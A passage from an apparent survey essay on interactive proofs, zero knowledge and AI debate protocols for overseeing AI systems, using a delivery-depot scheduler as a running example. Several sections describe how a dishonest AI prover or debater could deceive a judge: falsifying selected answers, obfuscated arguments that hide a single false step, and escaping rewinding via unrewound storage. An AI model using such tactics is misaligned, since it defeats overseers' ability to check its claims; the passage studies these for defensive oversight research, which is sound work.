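4. The verifier picks another random value, $y = 5$, and computes $g_2(5) = -56$. Putting $x=3$ and $y=5$ into the original constraints gives $(-7)(-2)(-4) = -56$ as well, so the verifier accepts.

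A value such as 3 doesn't correspond to any schedule, but the verifier can use it to catch a false claim. Suppose the afternoon slot is open, so that $g(x,y) = (x+y-xy)(1-x)$ and one valid schedule exists, but the prover still claims that the sum is 0. The correct first polynomial is $1-x^2$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. The prover therefore has to send a different polynomial, perhaps $x(1-x)$ again, which agrees with the correct one only at $x=1$. At $x=3$ this commits the prover to $-6$, but the true value is $-8$, so the next polynomial has to be false too. If the prover sends $-6+6y$, then $y=5$ gives 24, while the constraints give 14, and the verifier rejects.

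Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two of the 101 possible values. A lying prover therefore escapes detection with probability at most 2/101 in each round, or about 4% in total. A large enough modulus makes this probability as small as we like.

For eleven deliveries and ten slots, the protocol takes 110 rounds, one for each variable. Each variable occurs in 11 constraints, so each polynomial has at most 12 coefficients. With a modulus just above $2^{110}$, the prover sends about 18 kilobytes in all, and the verifier accepts a false claim with probability less than $10^{-30}$. The 730-line cutting-planes proof is probably no longer than the prover's messages. But the sumcheck protocol works about as well for any impossible set of constraints of this size, including those for which nobody knows a short written proof.

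The dispatcher now has very good reason to believe that no schedule exists, but has learned almost nothing about why. In the tiny depot, the whole conversation is two polynomials and a few numbers such as $-6$ and $-56$. These don't show that the shut slots prevent a schedule, or that opening either one would make a schedule possible. The dispatcher can see this anyway when there are only three constraints, but the transcript wouldn't help find the cause among 561.

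### IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Shortly after the sumcheck protocol appeared, Adi Shamir extended it to prove that the two classes are the same:

$$\mathrm{IP} = \mathrm{PSPACE}.$$

One half of the proof that IP = PSPACE is straightforward. A computer with polynomial memory can go through every possible series of coin tosses and replies, one at a time, and work out the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier. For the other half, Shamir turned "there exists" into sums and "for all" into products in quantified Boolean formulas, with extra steps to keep the degrees of the polynomials low.

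PSPACE contains NP, coNP and questions about who wins a game that lasts at most a polynomial number of moves. A player who sees a forced win in such a game could therefore convince one who doesn't, without going through the lines of play. The result surprised theorists because, as Chang and colleagues recount, many had believed that interactive proofs could not even cover all of coNP.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

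In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing except that the assertion is true (Vadhan 2007, *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*). Suppose a depot has three identical vans and a list of 100 pairs of deliveries that must not share a van. The scheduler wants to prove to the dispatcher that a valid allocation exists without revealing it. The scheduler shuffles the names of the vans at random, writes each delivery's van on a slip of paper, and locks each slip in its own box. The dispatcher chooses one of the 100 pairs, and the scheduler opens those two boxes. If the slips name different vans, they repeat the procedure with a new shuffle.

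If no valid allocation exists, at least one pair shares a van, so each round exposes the scheduler with probability at least 1%. After 2,000 rounds, the probability that a false claim goes undetected is at most about two in a billion. In each round the dispatcher sees only two different van names, and the shuffle makes every such pair of names equally likely. The dispatcher could have produced the same kind of record alone by picking two different names at random.

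The formal definition generalizes this observation by requiring, for every efficient verifier, an efficient simulator that, given only a true statement, produces records that no efficient test can distinguish from those of real conversations. So anything the verifier can compute after the conversation, it could have computed beforehand if it had known that the statement was true. A recording would not help the dispatcher convince a driver either, because the dispatcher could have made it up.

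The definition also covers verifiers that depart from the protocol. In the road-map example, a dishonest verifier could send a third map and learn whether it matches one of the other two. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the same leak in a protocol about squares in modular arithmetic, where the verifier can send the number 42 and learn whether it is a square.

In a digital version of the van example, encryption replaces the boxes. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. Theorists later extended this result to all of IP, so the scheduler could also prove in zero knowledge that no schedule exists.

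### Knowledge complexity as a distance

A proof should be able to reveal an amount between nothing and everything. In their first version, Goldwasser and colleagues measured this amount in bits, and illustrated this with a reporter who phones a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could have made up a realistic version of the conversation at home with probability 1/4, the officer has revealed at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

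They dropped this measure from the later version. Goldreich and Petrank (1997), in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, explain the problem with a prover who, half of the time, reveals a route that visits every point of a network once, and otherwise sends nothing. By the original measure this prover gives away one bit, the same as a prover who only states whether such a route exists. Goldreich and Petrank proposed several replacements:

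- The oracle measure counts the yes-or-no answers that an efficient simulator needs from an all-powerful helper to reproduce the conversation.
- The fraction measure is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the share of an unaided simulator's output that resembles the real conversation.
- The hint measure is the length of the shortest hint that enables a simulator to reproduce the conversation, where the hint depends only on the statement.

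The oracle and fraction measures never differ by more than four bits. The hint measure can be far larger than either. In one protocol the prover sends a single bit, but no hint of polynomial length can replace that bit.

These measures correctly handle some cases that other measures of inferential distance get wrong. They count the prime factors of a large number as new to a listener who already has the number. Time-bounded complexity, $K^t(x \mid y)$, does too, but it also counts random bits, which these measures count as nothing because the listener could have tossed coins instead. Goldwasser and colleagues explicitly rejected models that assume logical omniscience. Of the three replacements, the hint measure is the closest to time-bounded complexity.

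One serious fault of knowledge complexity as a measure of inferential distance, though, is that it leaves out conviction. The simulator only has to work for true statements, so a zero-knowledge proof has zero knowledge complexity even when it persuades the dispatcher of something they could never have worked out alone.

It also doesn't count anything the listener could have computed efficiently. A simulator can count deliveries and slots and print "there are eleven deliveries and only ten slots". By this measure the best explanation of the depot's problem therefore contains no knowledge, although a dispatcher who has spent all morning on the 561 constraints would learn a great deal from it. A high value doesn't guarantee insight either, as a list of prime factors shows. The measure is more useful as a limit, because a conversation with low knowledge complexity cannot give the listener much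 that would have been infeasible to compute.

### Provers with limited time

The original protocols for IP = PSPACE require too much computation from the prover. In the depot example with eleven deliveries, a prover that adds up the sum term by term must add $2^{110}$ terms, or about $10^{33}$. In general, according to *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the prover in these protocols takes $2^{\Omega(S \log S)}$ steps to prove the result of a computation that uses $S$ bits of memory, even if the computation itself was quick.

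In a doubly efficient proof for a computation of $T$ steps, the honest prover takes at most polynomial time in $T$, and the verifier takes far fewer than $T$ steps. Soundness must still hold against provers with unlimited computing power. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum built the first such proofs, which suit computations that split into many parallel parts. If the longest chain of dependent steps has length $D$, the verifier's time is roughly $D$ plus the length of the input, up to logarithmic factors.

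Computations that proceed in one long chain are harder. Chen, Hong and colleagues gave doubly efficient proofs with a polynomial-time verifier for every problem solvable in polynomial memory and time $n^{O(\log n)}$. The previous limit, from 2025, was $n^{O(\sqrt{\log n/\log\log n})}$. Their prover cuts the computation into segments and reports the contents of the memory at each cut. If the final result is false, at least one segment must be wrong, but a verifier who checked a few segments at random would probably miss it. The protocol requires the prover to send checksums, then adds conditions that a single error would violate in many places. A few random checks are then enough to find a violation, and the two parties repeat the process on smaller pieces.

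A scheduler that has searched for $T$ steps without finding a schedule can thus prove the outcome of its search with an amount of work polynomial in $T$. The proof does not shorten the search, and it convinces the dispatcher only that this program reported failure on these constraints.

### Human judgment as an oracle

Many questions that people want AI systems to answer depend on human judgment. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the example of an AI system that drafts a long legal contract. A person has to decide whether each passage is acceptable, but having a person read every draft during training would cost far too much. They model the person as an oracle that the prover and verifier can query but not inspect. In the depot, the oracle might answer questions such as "would this customer accept Thursday instead?"

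The sumcheck protocol fails here because in its last step the verifier evaluates the constraints at values such as $x=3$ and $y=5$. A formula can be evaluated at these values, but a person can't judge what they would mean. For example, a dispatcher can judge whether a customer would accept a morning or an afternoon delivery, but the question has no meaning for a delivery that goes out "3" in the morning and "5" in the afternoon. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that the theorem still holds if the verifier may also query a polynomial that extends the oracle to such values, but no person can supply that polynomial.

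A theorem relativizes if it remains true whatever oracle both parties can query. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Chang and colleagues proved that with a random oracle, which answers each query by a coin toss, the two classes differ with probability 1. Their example is the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$. A machine with little memory can query every string and keep track of whether the count is odd, but a polynomial-time verifier can query only a tiny fraction of them. Changing a single answer changes whether the count is odd, but the verifier will almost certainly not have queried that string. A prover that convinces the verifier before the change can therefore do so about as easily afterwards, when the claim is false.

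Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that for every time limit $t$, there are $t$-step computations with a random oracle that no verifier can check using a number of oracle queries that grows more slowly than $t$. A prover therefore saves the verifier hardly any work on these computations. The result holds even if the two parties can talk for many rounds, and even if the protocol only has to withstand cheating provers with limited computing power.

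The theorem shows that any method with a single prover must assume something about human judgments or about how the verdict depends on them. It does not rule out checking human judgments efficiently, because they are not random. Adding an opposing prover, as in debate, removes the need for such an assumption but requires one of the two provers to be truthful.

### Spot checks for error-tolerant verdicts

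Chen, Kalai and Xi assume that the computation is $\varepsilon$-robust, meaning that its verdict stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. The verdict can then be false only if more than that fraction of the answers are false, and random spot checks can find them. If more than 1% of the answers are false, the chance that 460 random checks find none of them is less than 1%, whether the computation used ten thousand answers or ten million.

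The easiest of their protocols to describe has three steps. The prover first commits to a complete list of questions and answers by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so it cannot alter the list later. It then proves that the verdict follows from the list, which requires no oracle because the list already contains the answers. Finally, the verifier picks random positions in the list, the prover reveals the questions and answers there, and the verifier checks those answers against the oracle.

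Chen and colleagues give versions for several settings. In the table, $2^{-\sigma}$ is the highest allowed chance of accepting a false verdict. Where judgments come in $d$ levels, those at each level may depend on the answers at earlier levels. The counts omit constant factors and, in the second row, logarithmic factors too.

| Setting | Secure against | Oracle queries by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
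| Robust verdict, judgments independent of one another | any prover | $\sigma/\varepsilon$ |
| Robust verdict, judgments in $d$ levels | any prover | $\sigma d/\varepsilon$ |
| Robust verdict, judgments in $d$ levels | provers limited to polynomial time | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Low-degree oracle, any verdict | provers limited to polynomial time | 1 |

The result in the last row needs no robustness, but assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so it is enough to check at one random point that the oracle maps the question polynomial's value to the answer polynomial's value. One can convert any database into such an oracle, and Chen and colleagues see this as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning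 model could imitate. If the oracle is a person, this method has the same problem as the sumcheck protocol, because the single query is at a point where human judgment has no meaning.

Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptography with the ability to save and restore a prover's state, which is peculiar to AI provers. The verifier asks about one position in the list, rewinds the model, and asks about another. The model cannot fit its second answer to the first question, because rewinding erased its record of that question. The protocol again uses on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ oracle queries, and it withstands provers with unlimited computing power. But the guarantee fails if the model can save information in storage that the verifier does not rewind.

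They tested the protocol on computations that made between $2^8$ and $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) oracle queries. The oracle was a small image classifier that predicted a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries to keep the chance of accepting a false result to at most $2^{-40}$. Spot checks can reach that level with so few queries only if a false result requires around 30% of the oracle's answers to be false, so these computations must have tolerated many false answers without changing their results. Checking was faster than redoing the computation only above about seven million queries, and it took an eighth of the time at the largest size.

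### Whether human judgments tolerate errors

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgments. People make mistakes, so a verdict that depends on every single answer would mean little. One can also rephrase a question or put it to several people and take the majority answer. If each of five people is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time.

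This argument works for accidental errors, but a dishonest prover chooses which answers to falsify. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 10,000 of its passages are acceptable, and exactly one is bad. The prover needs to falsify only that one judgment, and 460 random checks would find it with a probability of less than 5%. Asking five people about every passage makes the deception harder to find, since three false answers out of 50,000 are a smaller fraction than one out of 10,000. The contract example that Chen and colleagues use to motivate their work is therefore not robust if every passage has to be right. A verdict such as "most passages are clear" is much safer. If the true share is 75%, the prover has to falsify about a quarter of all the answers to reverse the verdict.

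Robustness is a stronger requirement when judgments depend on earlier ones. Under the definition Chen and colleagues use, changing an early answer counts as one change, even if it leads to different questions from then on. A verdict reached through a long chain of judgments would have to stay the same despite such changes.

People also contradict themselves, whereas the protocols assume an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question. If people change their answer to 1% of repeated questions, an honest prover would pass 460 checks only about 1% of the time. The verifier could allow some mismatches, but $\varepsilon$ would then have to be larger than the normal rate of inconsistency. The honest prover also needs the answers to all the questions, not just the ones the verifier checks. Unless people answer them all, the AI system has to predict human judgments almost perfectly.

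The scheduler's verdicts are hard to check. Suppose it reports that the delivery has to be dropped because none of 1,000 customers would accept a later slot. A single willing customer would make the verdict wrong, so the dispatcher can't rely on a sample and may have to ask all 1,000.

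## Theorems on debate and the cost to the judge

A second AI system, rewarded for every mistake it exposes in the scheduler's work, could save the dispatcher nearly all of those 1,000 calls. If the second system knows of a customer who would accept a later slot, it names that customer and the dispatcher makes one call. If it names nobody, the dispatcher has some reason to believe the scheduler. The second system can also refute the verdict that no schedule exists, by printing a schedule.

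Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed such contests in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems, here called Alice and Bob, give their answers and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides who wins, and the game is zero-sum. A lone prover can leave out whatever weakens its case, but in a debate the opponent gains by mentioning it.

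Debates can also be much shorter than the full case for an answer. In an example from the paper, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Instead of comparing beaches or temperatures, Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If both sides choose their strongest points, this single line of argument is evidence about all the arguments they could have made. The approach depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, which Irving and colleagues treat as a hypothesis to be tested in each setting.

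### What debate can decide in principle

A judge with polynomial time and no debaters can decide the problems in P. With one debater to supply evidence, the judge can decide those in NP. If Alice makes a statement and Bob gets one reply, the judge can decide claims of the form "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$ ...". Irving and colleagues observe that with a polynomial number of turns and perfect play on both sides, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. Shamir showed that a single prover is enough for the same problems, but his protocol uses polynomials and random numbers, which debate doesn't need.

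Their example of counting prime numbers shows how the debate works. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge asks for separate counts for 0–7 and 8–15. These must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Alice answers four and three, and Bob points to the second, because the true count is two. Alice then claims one prime in 8–11 and two in 12–15. Bob points to 12–15, and after two more splits Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3 and finds that it is not. For all numbers of up to 1,000 bits, the debate takes 1,000 splits, although there are $2^{1000}$ numbers.

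The final step can also be a question for a person, so the theorem still holds with a human-judgment oracle. Two provers can also settle whether a random oracle answers "yes" on an odd or even number of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$, which a single prover cannot. Alice states whether the number is odd or even for each half of the strings, and Bob points to the half she has wrong. After $n$ rounds one string is left, and the judge asks the oracle about it.

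In both examples Bob has to know which half is wrong, and finding out may take exponential time. The theorem does not account for this time because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### How little the judge has to read

In cross-examination, Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one faulty step. For the depot with eleven deliveries and ten slots, the scheduler could list all $10^{11}$ ways of giving each delivery a slot and, for each one, name two deliveries that share a slot. Reading the list at one entry per second would take about 3,000 years. But an opponent can identify a single entry with 37 bits, and the dispatcher only has to check whether the two deliveries named in that entry share a slot.

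In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) turned this into a measure of the judge's work. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function $f$, written $DQC(f)$, is the smallest number of bits of the input and transcript that a judge must read to always reach the right answer, provided the honest side plays well. Suppose a circuit computes $f$ with gates that each combine two bits, and Alice claims the result is 0.

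1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If Alice's own value for the last gate is 1, he can name that gate instead.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate, which takes $\log_2(\text{size})$ bits, and then Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs, which take three more.

If every gate is right, so is the final result, so a false result always gives Bob something to point to. Therefore

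$$DQC(f) \le \log_2(\text{size}) + 3.$$

For a circuit of $2^{40}$ gates, about a trillion, the judge reads at most 43 bits.

Cross-examination can also replace most of the judge's reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the computation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that the functions with $DQC(f) = O(\log n)$ are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. These are the functions that a computer can evaluate with a polynomial amount of memory and a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the input's length $n$.

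The judge can't read much less than this. If the judge reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, there are fewer than $2^\ell$ positions the judge could ever read. When the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge therefore has to read at least 20 bits. Tossing coins saves at most about three of them, even if the judge accepts being wrong a third of the time.

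Debate query complexity makes almost every claim look close when it is used as a measure of inferential distance. The upper bound for a claim that takes a trillion gates to check is at most ten bits higher than the bound for one that takes a billion. The measure counts only the bits the judge reads, though Alice's transcript for the trillion gates fills about 137 gigabytes. It also leaves out what the judge has to know about how the circuit is wired and the effort of understanding what the bits mean. At the end of the debate, the judge may know only that one gate correctly combined a 1 and a 0.

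Some debates also have short transcripts. If a circuit has few layers, Alice and Bob can walk from its last gate back to one input bit, taking turns to choose the next gate. The judge reads the path and that input bit, which come to 21 bits for a circuit with 20 layers.

As with proof length, it is hard to prove that a particular claim is far away by this measure. Showing that a problem in NP has a debate query complexity of at least $\log_2 n + 6$ would also show that it needs circuits with at least $8n$ gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for any explicit problem is about $5n$ gates.

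### Obfuscated arguments

Both kinds of debate rely on Bob to find Alice's error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often make this practically impossible. In debates between people about physics questions, they found arguments that both debaters knew were wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

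Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know it has factors. Alice nevertheless claims that it has none, arguing that no prime factor lies below some number $X$ and that none lies above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he could always tell, he could find a factor in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range.

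Bob can only answer that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest Bob could say the same about a good argument. When the judge checks individual steps, all of them are correct in the honest argument and almost all are correct in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because Bob could explain that factoring is hard while the proof behind the fast test is easy to check. They could not find a similar reply to the physics arguments. They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim $F$. Alice picks a statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues for both "$A$" and "if $A$ then $F$". Exactly one of these is false, whether or not $A$ is true. She can split each again in a similar way. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, of which 1,023 are true. If Bob cannot tell which of her chosen statements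 are true, he has to search for the false one at random.

A scheduler could do this with a day whose only valid schedule consists of 60 yes-or-no decisions. It claims that no valid schedule exists, and splits the claim into the cases where the first decision is "yes" and where it is "no". It then splits each case on the next decision, and so on. After all 60 decisions, only one of the $2^{60}$ cases is false. An opponent that has seen thousands of similar days may be almost certain that a valid schedule exists, but still be unable to find it.

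Debate can therefore establish much less when the debaters are limited. Barnes and Christiano compare what it can still establish to MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have written proofs that a randomized polynomial-time verifier can check. The judge can trust a conclusion only if the debaters could have written out and checked the whole argument for it, or if the argument is robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

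### Arguments that are short only for the explainer

Obfuscation matters most when an expert's reasons are much shorter than any version a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they cannot, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. The experts' concepts keep their own arguments short, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than simpler principles.

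*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) puts this in terms of computation by giving the AI system its own oracle, which represents everything the system has learned to recognize at a glance. A program can replace each query to this oracle with a longer series of steps that a person can judge. The post argues that such a replacement should exist for any AI reasoning, because human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, and translating one into the other should lengthen it by at most a polynomial factor. But a polynomial factor can still make the human version far too long to produce.

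Of the quantities considered so far, this lengthening is the closest formal counterpart to inferential distance. Suppose an AI system reaches a verdict in 1,000 steps, and each step rests on concepts that take 1,000 simpler steps to justify. A listener who accepts only the simpler steps then needs an argument of a million steps. If each of those needs 1,000 still simpler steps, the argument has a billion. The factor by which the argument lengthens depends on what the listener can already judge, and it may be quite different when the listener is the one explaining. It also includes reasoning that the listener could in principle have done alone, which conditional description length misses. Each level of concepts multiplies the length, so it adds to the logarithm of the length, by about ten bits for a factor of 1,000.

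Proof length in a shared system measures something similar, but it applies only when the explainer has a proof, and a learned heuristic may be reliable without one. Showing that a version a human can judge must exist doesn't give the AI system a way to find that version or work within it.

Debate seemed to avoid the need for the long version. Alice would write out her 1,000 steps, Bob would choose one, and she would expand only that step into 1,000 simpler ones. She would write 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Alice's first 1,000 steps may include claims that neither debater can check. If exactly one of those claims is false, Bob doesn't know which to choose.

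One idea in the post is for Bob to test whether Alice can answer the kind of questions she relies on. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has factors in various ranges. He knows the answers, so he can catch her if she pretends to know them too. This works only if he can create problems with known answers that look just like the ones in the debate. The post gives an example, based on a cryptographic hash function, where nobody can do this efficiently.

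*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate (2023)* avoids obfuscation by having Alice write out every step of her argument, each of which a person can judge. Bob points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks it with at most one question to a person. Bob can find the mistake by going through the steps himself if he can predict what a person would say about each. For an argument of $T$ steps, the honest side has the higher expected payoff and needs only slightly more than $T$ steps of work, even if its opponent uses far more. The number of questions to people does not grow with $T$.

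The method also has a version that allows for people not always giving the same answer to a question, which is a difficulty for the single-prover protocols. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say "yes", and the two debaters jointly draw an answer with that probability. If Bob disputes the probability, the judge asks the question repeatedly and compares the share of "yes" answers with it. This version works only if small errors in the probabilities don't change the verdict much.

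Doubly efficient debate therefore lets a judge assess a long argument with little work, but the AI systems must still write the whole argument. The method works for an argument of a million steps if the systems can produce them all, but it doesn't help when the version a human could judge is too long for even the AI systems to write.

### Estimating instead of finding the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes Bob's task from finding the mistake to estimating probabilities. In prover-estimator debate, Alice breaks her claim into $q$ sub-claims, and Bob gives probabilities for their answers. Alice then picks a sub-claim for which she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. After $d$ levels, a person judges what is left. Alice earns points only if she correctly predicts the direction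 of Bob's error, and she earns more when the error is larger.

Alice gains very little from obfuscation. Suppose one of her $q$ sub-claims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a probability of $1/q$ of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where he is off by only $1/q$. If she hides her mistake again at the next level, he is off by at most $1/q^2$.

Some honest arguments also fail. If a conclusion is sensitive to small errors in its sub-claims, Bob can cast doubt on all of it while being only slightly wrong about each part. The protocol therefore requires claims to be broken up in a stable way. A way of breaking up a claim is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong, however the errors are related. A proof with 100 essential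 steps has $\rho = 100$. For example, if each step is wrong 1% of the time and no two are wrong together, the conclusion is always wrong.

This definition dates from a revision in July 2026. An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The corrected theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected score of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, provided she can answer all the sub-claims and her argument is stable. For a dishonest Alice, some Bob keeps the average score to at most

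$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as one likes if Bob does more work.

This guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a judge may still get a particular one wrong. The right strategy for Bob depends on Alice's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it exists using a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. The bound on Bob's work also contains the factor $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about $10^{89}$ for 99.

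More importantly, the protocol leaves much of the original problem unsolved. Barnes and Christiano wanted to distinguish honest arguments that are long and delicate from dishonest ones that look the same, but prover-estimator debate rejects both. This protects the judge from being fooled, but an AI system that knows a true answer may be unable to get it accepted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that delicate claims will mostly be mathematical, so that debaters could prove them in a language such as Lean and debate the rest. That would not help with the scheduler's claim about its 1,000 customers, which is delicate but not mathematical.

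### Checking sub-claims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with random checks and gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of stable arguments. In its protocol, Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. If the verdict is too sensitive to errors in these answers, she loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, and the debate continues on that one in the same way until a person judges the last sub-claim.

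Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical method, and names 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of picking one that doesn't support the method is at least 17/66, or about one in four. If she names only 50 papers, her majority claim fails if just one of them doesn't support the method, and Bob's chance of picking such a paper may be as low as one in 50.

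Fractional block sensitivity extends this reasoning to any rule for combining sub-claims. Call a set of Alice's answers a reversing set if the verdict would change when exactly those answers were wrong. Give each answer $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$ so that every reversing set has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total for all the answers together:

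$$\mathrm{fbs} = \min\Bigl\{\sum_i t_i \;:\; \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every reversing set } B\Bigr\}.$$

In the first example, each of the 66 papers has weight 1/17, which gives a sensitivity of 66/17, or just under 4. In the second, each of the 50 papers has weight 1, so the sensitivity is 50.

Bob picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's claim is false, her wrong answers form a reversing set, so their weight is at least 1. If the total weight is at most $\rho$, he picks a wrong answer with probability at least $1/\rho$. That answer is a false claim, which Alice has to defend at the next level. After $d$ levels, she is caught with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$.

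The table gives $\rho^d$ for arguments that are five levels deep and have 99 sub-claims at every step.

| Rule at every level | Fewest errors that reverse the verdict | Sensitivity | Fifth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with 66 of 99 asserted | 17 | about 4 | 1,024 |
| Majority, with 50 of 99 asserted | 1 | 50 | 312,500,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 1 | 99 | about 9.5 billion |

The full argument has $99^5$, or about 9.5 billion, questions at the bottom. With a sensitivity of 4, about 4,700 debates are enough to catch a false claim with 99% probability, and each debate needs at most one human judgment. When every sub-claim has to be true, random checks do not reduce the number of human judgments needed.

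Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol protects the judge on each individual question, and Bob's best strategy doesn't depend on what Alice does. He also doesn't need to know which of her answers are wrong, so in the majority example a short program that picks papers at random could replace him. The protocol avoids obfuscation by giving up the main advantage of a second debater, which is that a knowledgeable opponent can point directly to the mistake.

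Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every step of an argument with $d$ levels has sensitivity at least $\rho$, and the questions at the bottom are all different, then a checker that is right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ needs at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ queries to the human-judgment oracle. For $\rho = 4$, five levels and a 1% error rate, that is about 1,004 queries. The bound holds because some reversing set receives few queries, however the checker spreads them. Changing the answers in that set would change the truth, but the checker would probably not detect it.

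The bound is consistent with doubly efficient debate because it counts an honest Bob's queries as well as the judge's. In doubly efficient debate, the judge asks only one question, but the debaters have to work through all 9.5 billion.

The proof treats human judgment as a black box, so the only way to learn an answer is to ask for it. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could open the box completely, as the proof that IP = PSPACE would require, but they suggest that a weaker assumption might lead to better protocols. People's answers are related. For example, a dispatcher who knows that every customer is closed on a public holiday can answer 1,000 questions about that day at once. Much of what people try to convey in an explanation is general knowledge of this kind, which the lower bound does not take into account.

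### What the judge ends up believing

A debate can lead a judge to the right verdict about a subject the judge doesn't understand. *AI safety via debate* describes a dispute over a mathematical proof of several thousand pages, which the debaters narrow down to whether a certain "free functor" is unique. They agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never met any of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. The reasoning is the same as for "the capital of the largest country", which refers to one city if there is one largest country and each country has one capital. The judge has reason to believe the result but could not use it for anything else.

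This works only if the judge accepts the premises on which the debaters agree, and the paper warns that Bob's best argument may use some that the judge does not accept. It also warns that people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, one line of argument may not be enough to correct it. The theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that the judge evaluates the last step correctly. The paper's possible remedies include training judges and taking a majority vote among several of them.

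Even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, a debate can influence what the judge believes about other questions. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can choose among true arguments. To show that a bridge is unsafe, for example, a debater can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance is to blame. Their analysis measures the information available to the judge, so it does not show how much a real judge's beliefs would change.

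## Theorems on explaining AI models and their decisions

When a dispatcher asks an AI scheduler to explain itself, the request can mean three things. A request for reproduction is for a description from which one could work out everything the scheduler would ever do. A request for justification is for the facts about today that made the scheduler decide as it did. A request for acceptability is for evidence that the depot should go along with the decision, however the scheduler reached it. Two recent impossibility theorems limit reproduction, although the two papers that prove them draw broader lessons for regulation.

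### Explanations as simpler functions

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function $g$ that approximates it. An explanation counts as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is at most some limit $k$. The explanation error function is the smallest error that any such explanation can achieve:

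$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \inf_{K(g) \le k} \mathcal{E}(f, g).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ can be the average error over a distribution of inputs or the worst error on any single input. Allowing longer explanations never increases the error, which reaches zero at $k = K(f)$ because $f$ can then serve as its own explanation.

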